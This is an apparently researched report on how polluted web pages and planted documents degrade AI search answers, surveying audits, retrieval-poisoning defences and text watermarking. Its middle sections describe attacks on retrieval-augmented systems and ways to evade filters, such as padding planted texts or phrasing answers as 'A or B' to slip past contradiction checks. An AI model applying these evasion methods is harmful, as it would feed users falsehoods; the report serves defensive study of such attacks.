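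Some errors clearly come from the model rather than from the retrieved documents. Google found the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but reported no record of his induction. Another overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, although according to its source the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. In the EBU study, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

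In other cases, the source was the problem. AI Overviews gave the wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum after drawing on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that disagreed. Copilot answered a 2025 question about bird flu by citing a 2006 BBC article as evidence that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Gemini answered a question about Elon Musk with a joke from a satirical programme on Radio France. Neither the BBC article nor the joke was pollution when published, so removing spam from the web wouldn't have prevented either mistake. Avoiding them required the retriever or the model to take account of the article's date and the programme's genre.

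In Oumi's test, 9% of the February overviews answered the question wrongly, which sets a rough upper limit on how often bad sources caused wrong answers. Some of those errors came from misreading, so the limit is lower still. It applies to obscure facts with a single right answer and doesn't cover mistakes in the additional details. Facebook pages appeared in 7% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones, a small difference for a source with no editors.

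The EBU's results also suggest that many of the errors come from chatbots misreading their sources. The chatbots had instructions to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible, yet a fifth of the answers still had significant inaccuracies.

Bad sources probably matter more for new or obscure falsehoods. When NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on foreign propaganda in July 2026, Claude's unsuccessful answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did. These sites may have misled Claude, or the hardest questions may have had few other sources. In a working paper described by NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

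### Models, search tools and the web all change at once

Oumi asked the same questions in October and February, but Google replaced the model in between and may also have changed its search software. The web also gained four months of new pages. Accuracy rose by 6 percentage points, but the test can't show how much each change contributed. For example, a better model could have added 10 points while a worse web took away 4.

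To separate the effects, researchers would need to run old and new models on old and new copies of the web, with the same search software throughout. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | 2024 copy of the web | 2026 copy of the web |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 80% correct | 72% correct |
| 2026 model | 90% correct | 86% correct |

An ordinary audit would see only the top-left and bottom-right cells and report an improvement from 80% to 86%. The full table shows that the web got worse. With the old model, accuracy drops by 8 points from the 2024 web to the 2026 web, and with the new model by 4. If $A(m,w)$ is the accuracy of model $m$ on web $w$, the observed change is

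$$A(\text{new},\text{new})-A(\text{old},\text{old})=\underbrace{A(\text{new},\text{old})-A(\text{old},\text{old})}_{\text{better model: }+10}+\underbrace{A(\text{new},\text{new})-A(\text{new},\text{old})}_{\text{worse web: }-4}$$

Changing the web first and the model second gives −8 for the web and +14 for the model. Both orders add up to 6, but the split differs because the new model is less affected by the worse web. The damage from pollution therefore depends on the model, so researchers should publish all four cells instead of one "pollution effect".

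Adding old and new search software would double the number of cells to eight and show whether better ranking can compensate for a worse web. Researchers would need to count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately in every cell, or their results would have the same ambiguity as NewsGuard's figures.

The questions would need answers that were the same in 2024 and 2026, which rules out "Who is the pope?" The test should also run each model without retrieval, because a 2026 model may have learned in training a fact that web pages from 2024 state incorrectly. Grossman and colleagues found that when they ran the same query twice, AI Overviews changed sources more often than ordinary search did, so each question would need several runs. Open models would be best, because anyone can keep a copy, while companies withdraw old versions of commercial models.

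Common Crawl's monthly snapshots could serve as the copies of the web. They contain the pages but not Google's index, rankings or spam filters, so an experiment on them would measure how much worse the pages had become. Google's filters might keep much of that decline from affecting answers. The later copy would also look worse if more newspapers had blocked Common Crawl's crawler between 2024 and 2026, even if the web itself had not changed.

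### Partial versions of the experiment

Several studies have held one of these factors constant. In a simulation, Yu and colleagues kept the models fixed while machine-written pages filled the pool of documents. Accuracy barely changed, but the researchers had generated those pages themselves. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, came closer to testing the real web. It asked chatbots about false claims and fake images before and after publishing its own articles on them, and several chatbots gave misinformation both times. Publishing one good page evidently doesn't guarantee a good answer, though the chatbots may also have changed between the tests.

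NPR and NewsGuard instead compared many systems on almost the same web. In mid-July 2026, they put 30 questions about 15 false claims to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. They left claims unchallenged less often than the ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above those results did so more often than the results. The scoring favored the search results, because a results page failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots did better despite this, but it may partly explain why the summaries did worse.

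The summaries also varied, with Google's debunking most of the claims and Bing's failing to debunk most of them. Since products drawing on the same web can differ this much, a company could make its answers much better or worse by changing its software. Researchers who repeated an audit a year later could then mistake the effect of new software for a change in the web.

Companies can also change their answers to the specific questions used in a test. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing an AI summary for them, and Google said it had already updated some of its responses. A second round with the same questions would partly measure those repairs, while a round with new questions could again end up comparing easy claims with hard ones. One solution is to write a large set of questions at the start, use a random sample of them in each round, and keep the rest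 secret.

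## Can a retrieval system defend itself?

A retrieval system can defend itself fairly well against a few planted documents if honest documents that answer the same question outnumber them. Most defences fail when planted documents are in the majority. Several filters that looked nearly perfect in published tests were detecting quirks of those tests.

### Filtering at the index

Filtering out bad pages at the index is efficient because the filter can check each page once instead of at every search. Yu and colleagues suggest flagging fluent pages that cite few sources, but they haven't tested the idea.

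Perplexity filters block text that is unusually hard to predict, because some attackers add strings of gibberish to make a retriever choose their page. They miss fluent falsehoods. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) ran such a filter on the texts that Zou and colleagues had planted for one set of questions, and it missed all of them. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found that planted and clean documents overlapped considerably in perplexity. Reversing the filter to block text that is too predictable would also block accurate machine-written pages and plain human prose.

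Another filter, DRS, learns how the embeddings of clean documents vary and blocks any document that doesn't fit the pattern. It is very fast, but when Kumar and Sahaym set it to block 1% of clean documents, it blocked 10% of them.

### Reranking and trusted sources

In the simulation by Yu and colleagues, a language model used as the reranker kept out nearly all the planted falsehoods, but the researchers consider such rerankers too expensive for many large systems. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) develops stronger poisoning attacks and concludes that reranking is not a sufficient defense.

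Changing the retriever takes less computation. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. One divides documents into parts to weaken the effect of planted text. Both made four kinds of attack less successful across four retrievers.

A system can also give more weight to sources it rates as reliable. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses search rank as a stand-in for reliability, because search engines have fought spam for decades and the top positions are the hardest for an attacker to reach. The system draws 20 random pairs from 50 documents, favouring those ranked higher. A model answers from each pair, and the system keeps the largest group of answers that don't contradict one another.

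Each document has 0.9 times the weight of the one above it, so the top one gets about 10% of the total. A random pair avoids a bad document of that weight 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). The researchers calculated that clean pairs should then be in the majority at least 97.9% of the time. But in their test, a malicious document got into the final selection for 61% of questions when it was in first place, 12% when it was in 25th and under 1% when it was last. Part of the gap exists because the system ignores irrelevant documents, which increases the weight of the rest, including the bad one.

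Trusting the ranking therefore helps against spam far down the results, but it does little against a page like Germain's hot dog article, which had almost no competition for the top place.

### Removing copies and clusters

An attacker who plants five texts about one question usually has a language model write all five from the same instructions, so the texts resemble one another. TrustRAG, built by Zhou and colleagues, therefore sorts the retrieved documents into two groups by their embeddings and discards a group whose members are too similar. It also checks for shared wording to avoid discarding a group that contains one planted document and several clean ones. *GuardRAG* (2026) works similarly, but first retrieves extra documents and removes duplicates.

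This kind of filter works better against several planted texts than against one. Zhou and colleagues tested the clustering stage alone with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, giving it five documents per question. The attack succeeded on 50% of questions with one planted document but on 2% with two, because the two formed a cluster.

An attacker can respond by making the texts less alike. *ShieldRAG* (2026) mixes texts from different attack methods and reports that clustering filters have difficulty removing all of them. Clean documents can also form a cluster, for example when several newspapers report the same announcement. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, TrustRAG's clustering stage discarded 24% of clean documents.

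Much of the published evidence for filters comes from tests in which the planted texts contain a giveaway. The code that Zou and colleagues released puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted text. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 evaluations of defences and confirmed that eight used texts built this way. Another five had a different giveaway, such as an unusual length or a phrase repeated up to ten times. Twelve of the 21 didn't report how many clean documents the filter blocked in normal use.

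The two researchers then deleted only the question from the planted texts, and the retriever still returned 93% of them. RAGuard, a filter that checks for uneven predictability within a document and unusual similarity to the query, missed 19% of the texts before the change and 76% afterwards. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), which introduced RAGuard, had tested it on texts reworded by GPT-4 or human writers, but not on texts without the question.

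Planted texts were also easier to detect when they were unusually short. When Kumar and Sahaym padded planted medical texts to a normal length with shuffled words, the share that TrustRAG's clustering stage missed rose from 0% to 83%. Their own filter missed 99% of the padded texts, because nearly all of the scores now fell on the clean side of its cutoff. The filter still scored a random planted text as more suspicious than a random clean one 95% of the time, and a new cutoff, set to block 5% of clean documents, would have reduced the misses to 32%. However, an operator would have to know that the attack had changed before moving the cutoff.

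Zhou and colleagues report that TrustRAG protects answers about equally well whether or not the planted text includes the question. They measured the final answers, after a second stage in which the model checks the documents against its own knowledge, so their finding doesn't contradict the padding result.

### Voting among documents

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each document separately, so a planted document can corrupt only the answer drawn from it. On multiple-choice questions, the system counts the answers as votes. On open questions, the same answer can be worded differently, such as "Everest" and "Mount Everest", so the system extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that occur often enough, and has the model write a final answer from these alone. If a document doesn't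 address the question, the model replies "I don't know", and the system ignores that reply.

Suppose a system retrieves ten documents on whether salt is safe for a lawn. Five correctly say that it kills grass, three planted ones say that it spares grass, and two don't mention salt. The truth wins by 5 votes to 3. If the system always retrieves ten documents, each new planted one pushes out an old one, and the result depends on which kind it replaces:

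| Additional planted documents | Vote if they replace silent documents first | Vote if they replace truthful documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5–3 | 5–3 |
| 1 | 5–4 | 4–4 |
| 2 | 5–5 | 3–5 |
| 3 | 4–6 | 2–6 |

Two more planted documents overturn the result if they replace truthful ones, and three if they replace silent ones first.

The same arithmetic gives RobustRAG its guarantee. If the honest documents that remain give $t$ votes to the leading answer and $w$ to the runner-up, then $k'$ planted documents can't change the winner as long as

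$$t-w>k'$$

In the original example, $t=5$, $w=0$ and $k'=3$, so the result is safe whatever the planted documents contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. But the guarantee covers at most $k'$ planted documents, and it protects the answer that honest documents support, even if those documents are mistaken.

Xiang and colleagues found that with one malicious document out of ten, the correct answer was guaranteed for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions about the news, but only 26% to 38% of questions with short free-form answers. With five malicious documents out of ten, it was never guaranteed. The attacks they tried did less damage than this worst case, succeeding at most 15% of the time with one malicious document.

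Reducing answers to keywords loses information, which matters most for long answers. ReliabilityRAG avoids this. In its version for small sets of documents, a second model checks every pair of separate answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, preferring higher-ranked documents in a tie, and gives the model those documents in full. In the lawn example, it would choose the five truthful documents. When GPT-4o-mini wrote short biographies without an attack, a judge model scored them 80 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG, 61 with RobustRAG and 81 with no defence.

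ReliabilityRAG also did well on news questions. Without a defence, one false document ranked first cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 77% to 45%. With ReliabilityRAG, accuracy was 76% before the attack and 70% during it. Its formal guarantee covers attacks on up to a fifth of the documents, but only if the contradiction checker makes few mistakes and there are many documents. With a perfect checker, it would cover attacks on any number below half. In simulations with an imperfect checker and ten relevant documents, the method held up against about three malicious ones.

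The phrase "relevant documents" matters because many retrieved documents don't contain the correct answer. Shen and colleagues retrieved text through Google for three sets of questions, and on average only 19% to 31% of the documents contained it. At that rate, ten documents would supply two or three votes for the correct answer, so three planted documents could win the vote. The percentages are probably underestimates, because the study used the short extracts that Google displays, which often cut off the useful part. But the five truthful documents in the lawn example may still be more than a system can expect to retrieve.

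Generating separate answers takes extra computing time. Xiang and colleagues found that RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an undefended system, while Zhou and colleagues measured 11 to 12 times. Zhou's team counted 11 model calls per question, so running them in parallel would probably reduce the time considerably. ReliabilityRAG increased the typical time for ten documents from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds with one small model.

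### Why copies break the vote

Voting relies on sources making independent mistakes, but copies repeat the same mistake. If a seed company's blog wrongly says that salt doesn't harm grass, and four other sites rewrite the post, the wrong answer wins 5 to 3 against three accurate gardening guides. RobustRAG's guarantee would then protect the wrong answer, even though nobody has attacked the system.

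A standard formula from statistics shows how much copying reduces the value of extra sources. Suppose $n$ sources each estimate the same quantity, their errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between the errors of two sources is $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\,r\bigr)$$

With independent sources, it would be $\sigma^2$ divided by the number of sources. The effective number of sources is therefore

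$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

| Average correlation between errors | What ten sources are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. A hundred would be equivalent to just under 2, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$. The formula is exact for averages and only a guide for votes, but in both cases retrieving more sources barely helps once they share their errors.

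Removing duplicates before the vote catches exact copies but misses reworded ones and articles that rely on the same press release without sharing any wording. To discount those properly, a system would need to know where each page got its claim, which often can't be determined from the text.

### When polluted documents are the majority

Most defences assume that polluted documents are a minority, because a system that has only the documents needs that assumption. If five documents say that salt kills grass and five say that it doesn't, the count doesn't show which five were planted. Xiang and colleagues note that even a person couldn't answer accurately from the retrieved passages alone unless the useful ones outnumbered the malicious ones.

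The assumption is reasonable for a single attacker and a well-covered question, since capturing most of the top results is hard. Long-term pollution can break it without a coordinated attack, as false pages accumulate and honest sites repeat them. The assumption depends on whether true pages outnumber false ones on the question someone asks, not on how much of the whole web is machine-written, so in a data void a single false page can be enough to break it.

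A vote can also fail well before half of the pages are false. If 20% of the pages answering a question repeat the same falsehood, and a system draws ten at random from a large pool, at least five of the ten will be false about 3% of the time. If 40% of the pages are false, that rises to about 37%. A real retriever doesn't draw at random, so spam written to match likely queries would make up at least half of the ten pages more often than these figures suggest.

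### Checking against what the model knows

A model can use its own knowledge to override a polluted set of documents. In TrustRAG's second stage, the model first writes down what it knows about the question. It then compares this with the retrieved documents, sets aside conflicting or irrelevant ones, and decides which source to rely on.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

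| Planted documents out of five | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 61% | 82% |
| 1 | 26% | 51% | 82% |
| 3 | 3% | 23% | 84% |
| 5 | 2% | 11% | 83% |

In the last row, every document was planted, so the correct answers must have come almost entirely from the model. Llama could answer 70% of these questions without any documents. The test shows that TrustRAG can ignore retrieved documents when it should, but not that it would help with questions the model can't answer alone. TrustRAG also takes about twice the usual running time.

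People often use retrieval for exactly those questions. Without retrieval, the two open models that Xiang and colleagues tested answered only 8% and 2% of a set of news questions correctly. Shen and colleagues used the same questions to test Astute RAG, an earlier method that also weighs documents against the model's knowledge. Without an attack, it cut Mistral 7B's accuracy from 64% to 43% and GPT-4o-mini's from 77% to 60%, though a third model improved slightly. A model that relies too heavily on its own knowledge will reject true news. The losses on Natural Questions were much smaller.

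Telling a model to be careful can backfire. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) added an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence. When one of five passages was planted, the share of answers that endorsed the attacker's claim rose from 35% to 61% on one set of questions and from 42% to 55% on another. They don't establish why the instruction had this effect.

Dahal and Xiong also compared each answer with and without a defence, to find new errors as well as prevented ones. At first, they counted every mention of the false claim as a successful attack, as many studies do. By that count, their adapted version of TrustRAG stopped 20 attacks out of 100 but caused 20 others to succeed, so it seemed to have no net benefit. When they read the answers, they confirmed 16 of the prevented attacks but only 6 of the new ones. In the other 14 cases, the model had mentioned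 the false claim while questioning or rejecting it.

TrustRAG may also have made the answers less useful. On 200 questions with no planted text, the grading model couldn't classify 147 of TrustRAG's answers as correct or incorrect, compared with 80 of the undefended system's. Dahal and Xiong note that a defended system can avoid endorsing falsehoods by giving vague answers.

### Declining to answer

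Some systems look for signs of an attack in the retrieval scores and decline to answer if they find any. A planted passage written to match the question may score far above everything else, leaving a suspicious gap in the scores. Dahal and Xiong set two detectors of this kind to raise a false alarm on about 1% of clean questions. With one planted passage, each detector caught 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's claim. When five planted passages filled all five places in the retrieved results, the detectors caught none of 96 such answers, probably because passages written in the same way get similar scores and none stands out.

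Data voids require a different test, because an honest page may also be the only one on its subject. The system could check pages for shared wording, common ownership and links to the same original, then estimate how many independent sources address the question, which would be one for Germain's hot dog contest.

When a retrieval system finds only one source for an answer, naming the source is often better than refusing to answer. A roofing contractor's website may be the only source for its opening hours, and it is probably right. Adding "according to the company's own website" is enough for opening hours, and is a useful warning if the claim is that the company is the best in France. Declining makes more sense when the only source for a drug dose is one unsupported page.

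### Tracing a wrong answer

After someone reports a wrong answer, the operator needs to find the documents responsible. RAGOrigin, a system presented in *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), narrows the corpus to a small set of candidates, scores each one's responsibility for the answer, and sets a cutoff that adapts to the case. But Kumar and Sahaym examined texts from its evaluation and found that all 500 poisoned texts contained the target question and none of the 9,500 clean texts did, so the test may have been too easy.

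A simpler method is to remove a suspect passage and run the question again. In one of Dahal and Xiong's tests, five planted passages per question caused 90 new answers containing the attacker's claim, and 87 of these disappeared when the researchers removed all five. In 91 of the 92 cases where the claim appeared, at least one planted passage could produce it alone. Removing just one passage would rarely have been enough, since the other four might work just as well.

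Tracing begins only after somebody notices a wrong answer, so it can't protect the first person to get one. It is most practical in a private corpus, where the operator can delete the file that caused the error and look for others from the same source. A search company can remove a page from its index, but the page stays on the web, where other systems can find it.

### Attackers who know the defence

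*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested 13 attacks and seven defences and concluded that none of the defences gave robust protection. It also found that the attacks were much less effective on expanded versions of the standard question sets, so ordinary tests may overstate how well both attacks and defences work.

Attackers do better when they can study the defence. Kumar and Sahaym built an attack against their own filter, and 98% of the planted documents got past it. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) tested a filter that examines how much attention a model gives each passage. Attacks designed to evade it succeeded 22% of the time on average and 35% at most. The researchers mostly chose questions on which earlier attacks had worked, which favoured the attacker, but each attack took a lot of computing time.

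Evading a defence can make the planted text less persuasive. Shen and colleagues realised that their contradiction checker rarely flags an answer of the form "A or B" when the correct answer is A. When they put such answers in a malicious document that was ranked first, it was selected for 72% of questions instead of 61%. Accuracy didn't fall, because a model that read "A or B" alongside several documents that gave "A" usually answered A.

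*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar effect in a system that answers questions about building rules. It tested three attacks, each designed to evade one layer of the defence, and none did better than an ordinary attack. One placed the false figure beside a genuine supporting sentence, which apparently made the model less likely to replace the correct figure. These results are limited evidence that the defence is strong, because another of the attacks failed to produce any planted text for 40 of its 72 targets.

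RobustRAG's guarantee is valuable because it doesn't depend on guessing what attackers will try. Attackers can still defeat it by planting more documents than it allows for.

### What strict filtering costs

Every filter also blocks some honest documents. Kumar and Sahaym measured this on four collections, using their own versions of several defences on a computer without a graphics processor. One of these defences, a contradiction filter, follows ReliabilityRAG's approach.

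| Defence | Clean documents blocked | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0.3% | 0.5 seconds |
| Near-duplicate removal | 3.9% | under 0.001 seconds |
| RAGuard | 9.8% | 0.5 seconds |
| DRS | 10.3% | under 0.001 seconds |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage | 24.4% | 0.1 seconds |
| Contradiction filter | 42.0% | 7.3 seconds |

If 2 documents in 100 are planted and a filter blocks both along with 10% of the rest, it removes about 12 documents, about 10 of which were not planted.

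Defenses may discard some kinds of honest page more often than others. A method that keeps the largest group of consistent documents discards a correct minority just as it would discard an attacker's pages. One example of a correct minority is the first paper to overturn an accepted medical belief, which contradicts the earlier papers on the subject.

A system that trusts rank, links or reputation puts new sites at a disadvantage, because they have not had time to earn them. It can also entrench old errors, because established pages keep their advantage over newer pages that correct them.

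Small languages have fewer pages to compare. If three honest Latvian pages agree on an answer, RobustRAG's rule can protect it against at most two planted ones. Perplexity filters calibrated on English may also misclassify text in other languages, as Open Pangram did with pages that mixed languages. Searching in English and translating the results would help with general-knowledge questions, but not with one about a Latvian town council.

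An operator can limit these losses by filtering strictly only where errors are dangerous. Let $p$ be the probability that a document is planted, and let $\rho$ be how many times worse it is to admit a planted document than to block an honest one. Blocking does less expected harm when $p\rho>1-p$, or

$$p>\frac{1}{1+\rho}$$

For restaurant tips, the two mistakes might be equally bad ($\rho=1$), so the system should block a page only if it is more likely than not to be planted. For drug doses, $\rho$ might be 99, and a 1% chance that the page is planted would be enough to block it. Kumar and Sahaym tried this rule on 26 combinations of collection and attack. In 12 of them, it made the same decisions as a fixed cutoff of 50%, in some cases because the planted texts were so easy to spot that hardly any scores fell between the two cutoffs. The rule reduced harm on some texts that were harder to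 spot, but it works only if the filter's probabilities are realistic.

For questions with more than one defensible answer, Shen and colleagues suggest that the system look for several large groups of highly ranked documents, with the documents in each group agreeing with one another. The system could then summarise each view or ask the user to clarify the question. This would keep some minority views in the answer, but it would also include a hoax if enough highly ranked pages supported it.

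## Can the supply of information be protected?

The supply of information can be only partly protected. AI companies can mark the text their models write, search engines can penalise spam, and publishers can produce better pages. Of these measures, marking advanced most in 2026, because European law now requires it, but a mark doesn't show whether a text is true. Source ratings and exclusion lists address accuracy more directly, though most of the evidence for them comes from organisations that sell or propose them.

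### Detectors, watermarks and provenance records

There are three main ways to tell that a machine wrote something.

| Method | Who must act | What a positive result shows | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Anyone who wants to check a text | The style resembles that of known models | New models, unusual human prose |
| Text watermark | The company that runs the model | Its model probably chose many of the words | Thorough rewriting, very short text |
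| Provenance record | The maker of the software or camera | Which tool produced or changed the file | Screenshots, re-saving, copying the text out |

Detectors work without help from AI companies, so they are the only option for text that nobody marked. They are wrong too often to justify deleting pages automatically, but human checkers can use them to decide where to start, as Wiki Education's staff found.

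A text watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's word choices. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. After "The weather today was cold and", a model might equally well write "overcast" or "grey". Normally the choice depends on a random number, but a watermarked model uses a secret key and the few preceding words instead. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can count how often the words match those picked using the key.

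In a simplified version, every free choice is between two equally good words. Human text matches the key about half the time by chance. If a text has $n$ free choices and $m$ of them match, the detector can measure how far the result lies above chance:

$$z=\frac{m-n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

If a fraction $s$ of the model's choices survive editing and the rest match only by chance, the expected score is

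$$z\approx s\sqrt{n}$$

An unedited text with 25 free choices scores 5, a score that fewer than one in a million human-written texts would reach. If only 30% of the choices survive editing, the text needs about 280 of them to reach the same score. Editing can also destroy a larger share of the choices than the share of words changed, because changing one word disturbs the choices that follow it. If the key uses the four preceding words and an editor changes one word in ten at random, only about 59% of the choices survive ($0.9^5$).

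Text is harder to watermark than images because it offers fewer free choices. Software can slightly alter millions of colour values in a photograph without anyone noticing. But after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, which leaves no choice of words to carry a watermark. Watermarks are therefore weakest in dry factual prose, which retrieval systems need most.

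Anthropic says that when Google DeepMind watermarked some of Gemini's answers, users rated them no differently, although some critics argue that steering a model's word choices must make its writing worse. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's marking code, accepts that quality suffers in very short texts, so the code exempts anything under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The exemption is reasonable, but it covers most product reviews and forum comments, including remarks as short as the ones Zhang and colleagues planted.

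A provenance record is a signed note in a file's metadata, usually in the C2PA format, which camera makers and photo-editing software use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*, the coalition behind the standard had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, but adoption was still uneven. If a ministry signs a PDF, the record could help a retrieval system confirm that a copy on an unfamiliar site came from the ministry. But the record is lost when someone pastes the PDF's text into a web page.

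None of these methods checks whether a claim is true. The hoax paper on bixonimania could have carried a valid signature. When Claude translates a Latvian town council's page into English, the translation carries a watermark because Claude chose the words, even though the facts are the council's. A system that blocked watermarked pages would exclude that translation, but it would keep the page recommending salt for lawns if a person had written it.

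A reader can learn even less from a missing mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists several reasons why Claude's text may lack one, including paraphrasing and the use of certain older models with non-default settings. Other companies use other keys, so Anthropic's detector can't recognise their text.

### What European law requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Its second paragraph requires companies that offer generative AI to mark the output in a form that software can read. A late amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. That grace period has just ended, as Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It is too early to know how many companies comply.

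Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks* notes that companies have no duty to mark anything their systems generated before 2 August. The machine-written text that accumulated online in the first three and a half years after ChatGPT's release will therefore stay unmarked.

A voluntary code of practice spells out how to comply. It normally requires two layers of marking, such as signed metadata plus a watermark. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that one layer is enough for free-form text, because such text can't carry metadata. By 18 November, the European Commission had counted 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three Chinese companies that have published the weights of strong models, aren't on the list. The law applies to companies that offer AI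 systems in the EU whether or not they sign. But anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can usually switch off this kind of watermark, because the software that picks each word adds it.

A separate rule requires publishers to visibly label AI-generated text about matters of public interest. The duty lapses if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude’s Text*. Under the code, a publisher has to identify the responsible person and document its review process, but it needn't record each review, so an inspector would struggle to tell careful editing from a quick glance. Most of the commercial spam that affects AI answers, such as lists of the best fitness trackers, probably isn't about matters of public interest, so the rule wouldn't cover it.

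Retrieval systems can hardly use the new watermarks yet. The law firm PLMJ explains that the code restricts access to watermark detection in free-form text to specialists because the method is less reliable there. Anthropic offers its text detector only in a private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, plus some businesses that must check their own Claude output. Its list doesn't mention search engines. One reason to limit access is that a spammer with a detector could keep rewording a page until the mark disappeared.

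By 2 February 2027, companies that signed the code must make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service that sends each text to the right detector. Running a text through many detectors raises the chance of a false flag. If ten detectors each wrongly flag one human text in 1,000, together they will wrongly flag almost one in 100.

In simulations by Druck and Smith, answers converged when a model retrieved articles that repeated what it had written earlier. OpenAI or Google could try to reduce this effect using only its own watermark key, by checking retrieved pages for its watermark and limiting how many marked pages count as evidence on one question. Google already watermarks most of the text its models generate, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*. The method would miss answers that people had reworded and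 would also discount honest translations produced by the model, so giving marked pages a lower weight would be safer than banning them.

### Spam rules

Since May 2026, Google's definition of spam has included "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". A site that uses spam tactics to get its brand into an AI Overview can face a penalty, according to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. PPC Land notes that this was a clarification more than a new rule. Google finds violations with automated systems and sometimes human reviewers, and can lower a site's ranking or remove the site from the results.

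The rules concern a page's purpose and methods, not its accuracy. They prohibit a company from publishing 500 near-identical pages of correct lawn advice to win traffic, but they allow a gardener to post a sincere, mistaken recommendation to use salt. The rules can still reduce false claims indirectly, because mass production is the least expensive way to fill a gap in the results. They offer little protection against one well-placed page.

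One of the policies covers pages that benefit from the reputation of the site hosting them. Google generally assumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its site, which gives advertisers a reason to place their pages on respected sites. Outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Google may penalise such pages. For users inside the area, Google may only treat that part of the site as separate and rank it on its own merits. The policy doesn't apply to forums, comment sections and other sites built for users' posts, which is where the vendor in the $14 purchase worked. Google's other spam rules might still apply to such posts, but the platforms are better placed to remove them because they can see who controls an account.

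There is little public evidence on how well enforcement works. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google finished rolling out a spam update in late June 2026, but this doesn't show how many polluted pages disappeared or how many legitimate ones did. To find out, researchers could save the pages cited for a fixed set of questions before an update and repeat the searches afterwards. They would also have to check other companies' systems, which Google's penalties don't cover.

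### Source ratings

In May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension could show its reliability scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. The Russian state news agency TASS, for example, gets 15 points out of 100 and a warning to "proceed with maximum caution". The scores appear only for people who pay $4.95 a month, and they do not affect which pages the chatbots read.

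Chatbots seldom supply this information themselves. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a NewsGuard audit of 168 answers about American elections from seven chatbots. Nearly half of the answers cited a site that looked like a local newspaper but belonged to a political network, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. The prompts involved twelve of these sites, so chatbots probably cite them less often when answering ordinary election questions. The lack of warnings is still striking, because readers can't tell who owns *The Alaska Independent* from its name.

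Some chatbots assess their sources when the warning signs are obvious. In NPR's test, researchers asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, and ChatGPT answered that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Such assessments can cover sites that no company has rated, and they address the claim itself instead of the site's general record. The election audit suggests that chatbots don't assess sources this way reliably.

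Ratings, by contrast, are consistent, but they describe whole sites, so one score for Reddit would be little help in judging a particular comment. The extension covers about 13,000 news and information sites, but AI answers also cite shops, company pages and blogs that no news-rating service would cover.

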